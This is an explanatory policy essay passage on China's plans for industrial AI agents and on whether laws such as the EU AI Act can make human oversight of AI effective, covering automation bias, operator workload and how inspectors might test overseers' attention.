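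### China's plans for industrial agents

China is promoting industrial AI agents, software that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. A January 2026 action plan set targets of 1,000 high-level agents and 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027 (Global Times, *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation*, 2026). An industry ministry official said AI adoption among larger manufacturers exceeded 30% (Global Times, *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026).

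CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 included a forum on how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability. A forum can help to develop common tests, but it doesn't require any factory to use them. The plan's published targets are for numbers of agents and datasets, so a factory could help to meet them with an agent that nobody had tested for rare failures.

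### Can a law make oversight work?

The first argument for mandatory oversight is responsibility. CISA and its partners hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and a named person with the power to stop a system can act on that responsibility. That person may also know something that no sensor measures, such as that a batch has been cancelled. A legal right to intervene protects them if a manager wants to keep the machine running, and it interferes little with normal operation because they don't have to use it.

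The objection to requiring human review by law is that the law can't make the reviewer pay attention. Experiments on trust and vigilance suggest that her attention will decline as the machine's record improves. Her presence may then make matters worse by reassuring everyone else. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes a speaker named Walter: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." He added that people stop worrying about an AI system once they know a human looks over it.

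Under the EU AI Act, human oversight is one safeguard among several. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for risk management, data, record keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so having a human reviewer does not excuse an unreliable model. Article 14 describes oversight as especially relevant to risks that remain despite these other requirements.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias is harder to defend. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn operators about over-reliance, but it can't stop a plant from giving one operator 200 control loops to watch. Article 26, which sets out the plant's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. It requires only that the operator have the necessary support, which a court could read as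 including a reasonable workload.

A duty to make people aware of the bias may also achieve little. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most students who received only a warning still missed the automatic aid's first failure. A supplier could put the same warning in a manual and argue that it had met its duty.

Enforcement is difficult for the same reason. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether an organisation meets these requirements. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works and that a company has named an overseer, but neither check shows whether the overseer would notice an error. Another IAPP article describes companies that assume an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight. This is a practitioner's observation and not a survey finding, but a chart is much easier to produce than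 evidence that an overseer is paying attention.

Suppose two plants each name a trained operator, give her a stop button and keep their logs for six months. One operator has time to investigate each exception and catches 70% of the errors inserted to test her. The other handles an alarm every two minutes and catches 30%. The two plants' paperwork could look identical, so an inspector would have to ask for the detection rates to see the difference.

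A regulator could require plants to measure operators' attention, even though it can't require attention itself. An inspector could check whether a plant tests operators with planted errors, runs emergency drills and limits workload. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that people can oversee a system "effectively" and doesn't say what share of errors they must catch. An inspector who found that operators caught 30% of planted errors would still have to decide whether that was good enough.
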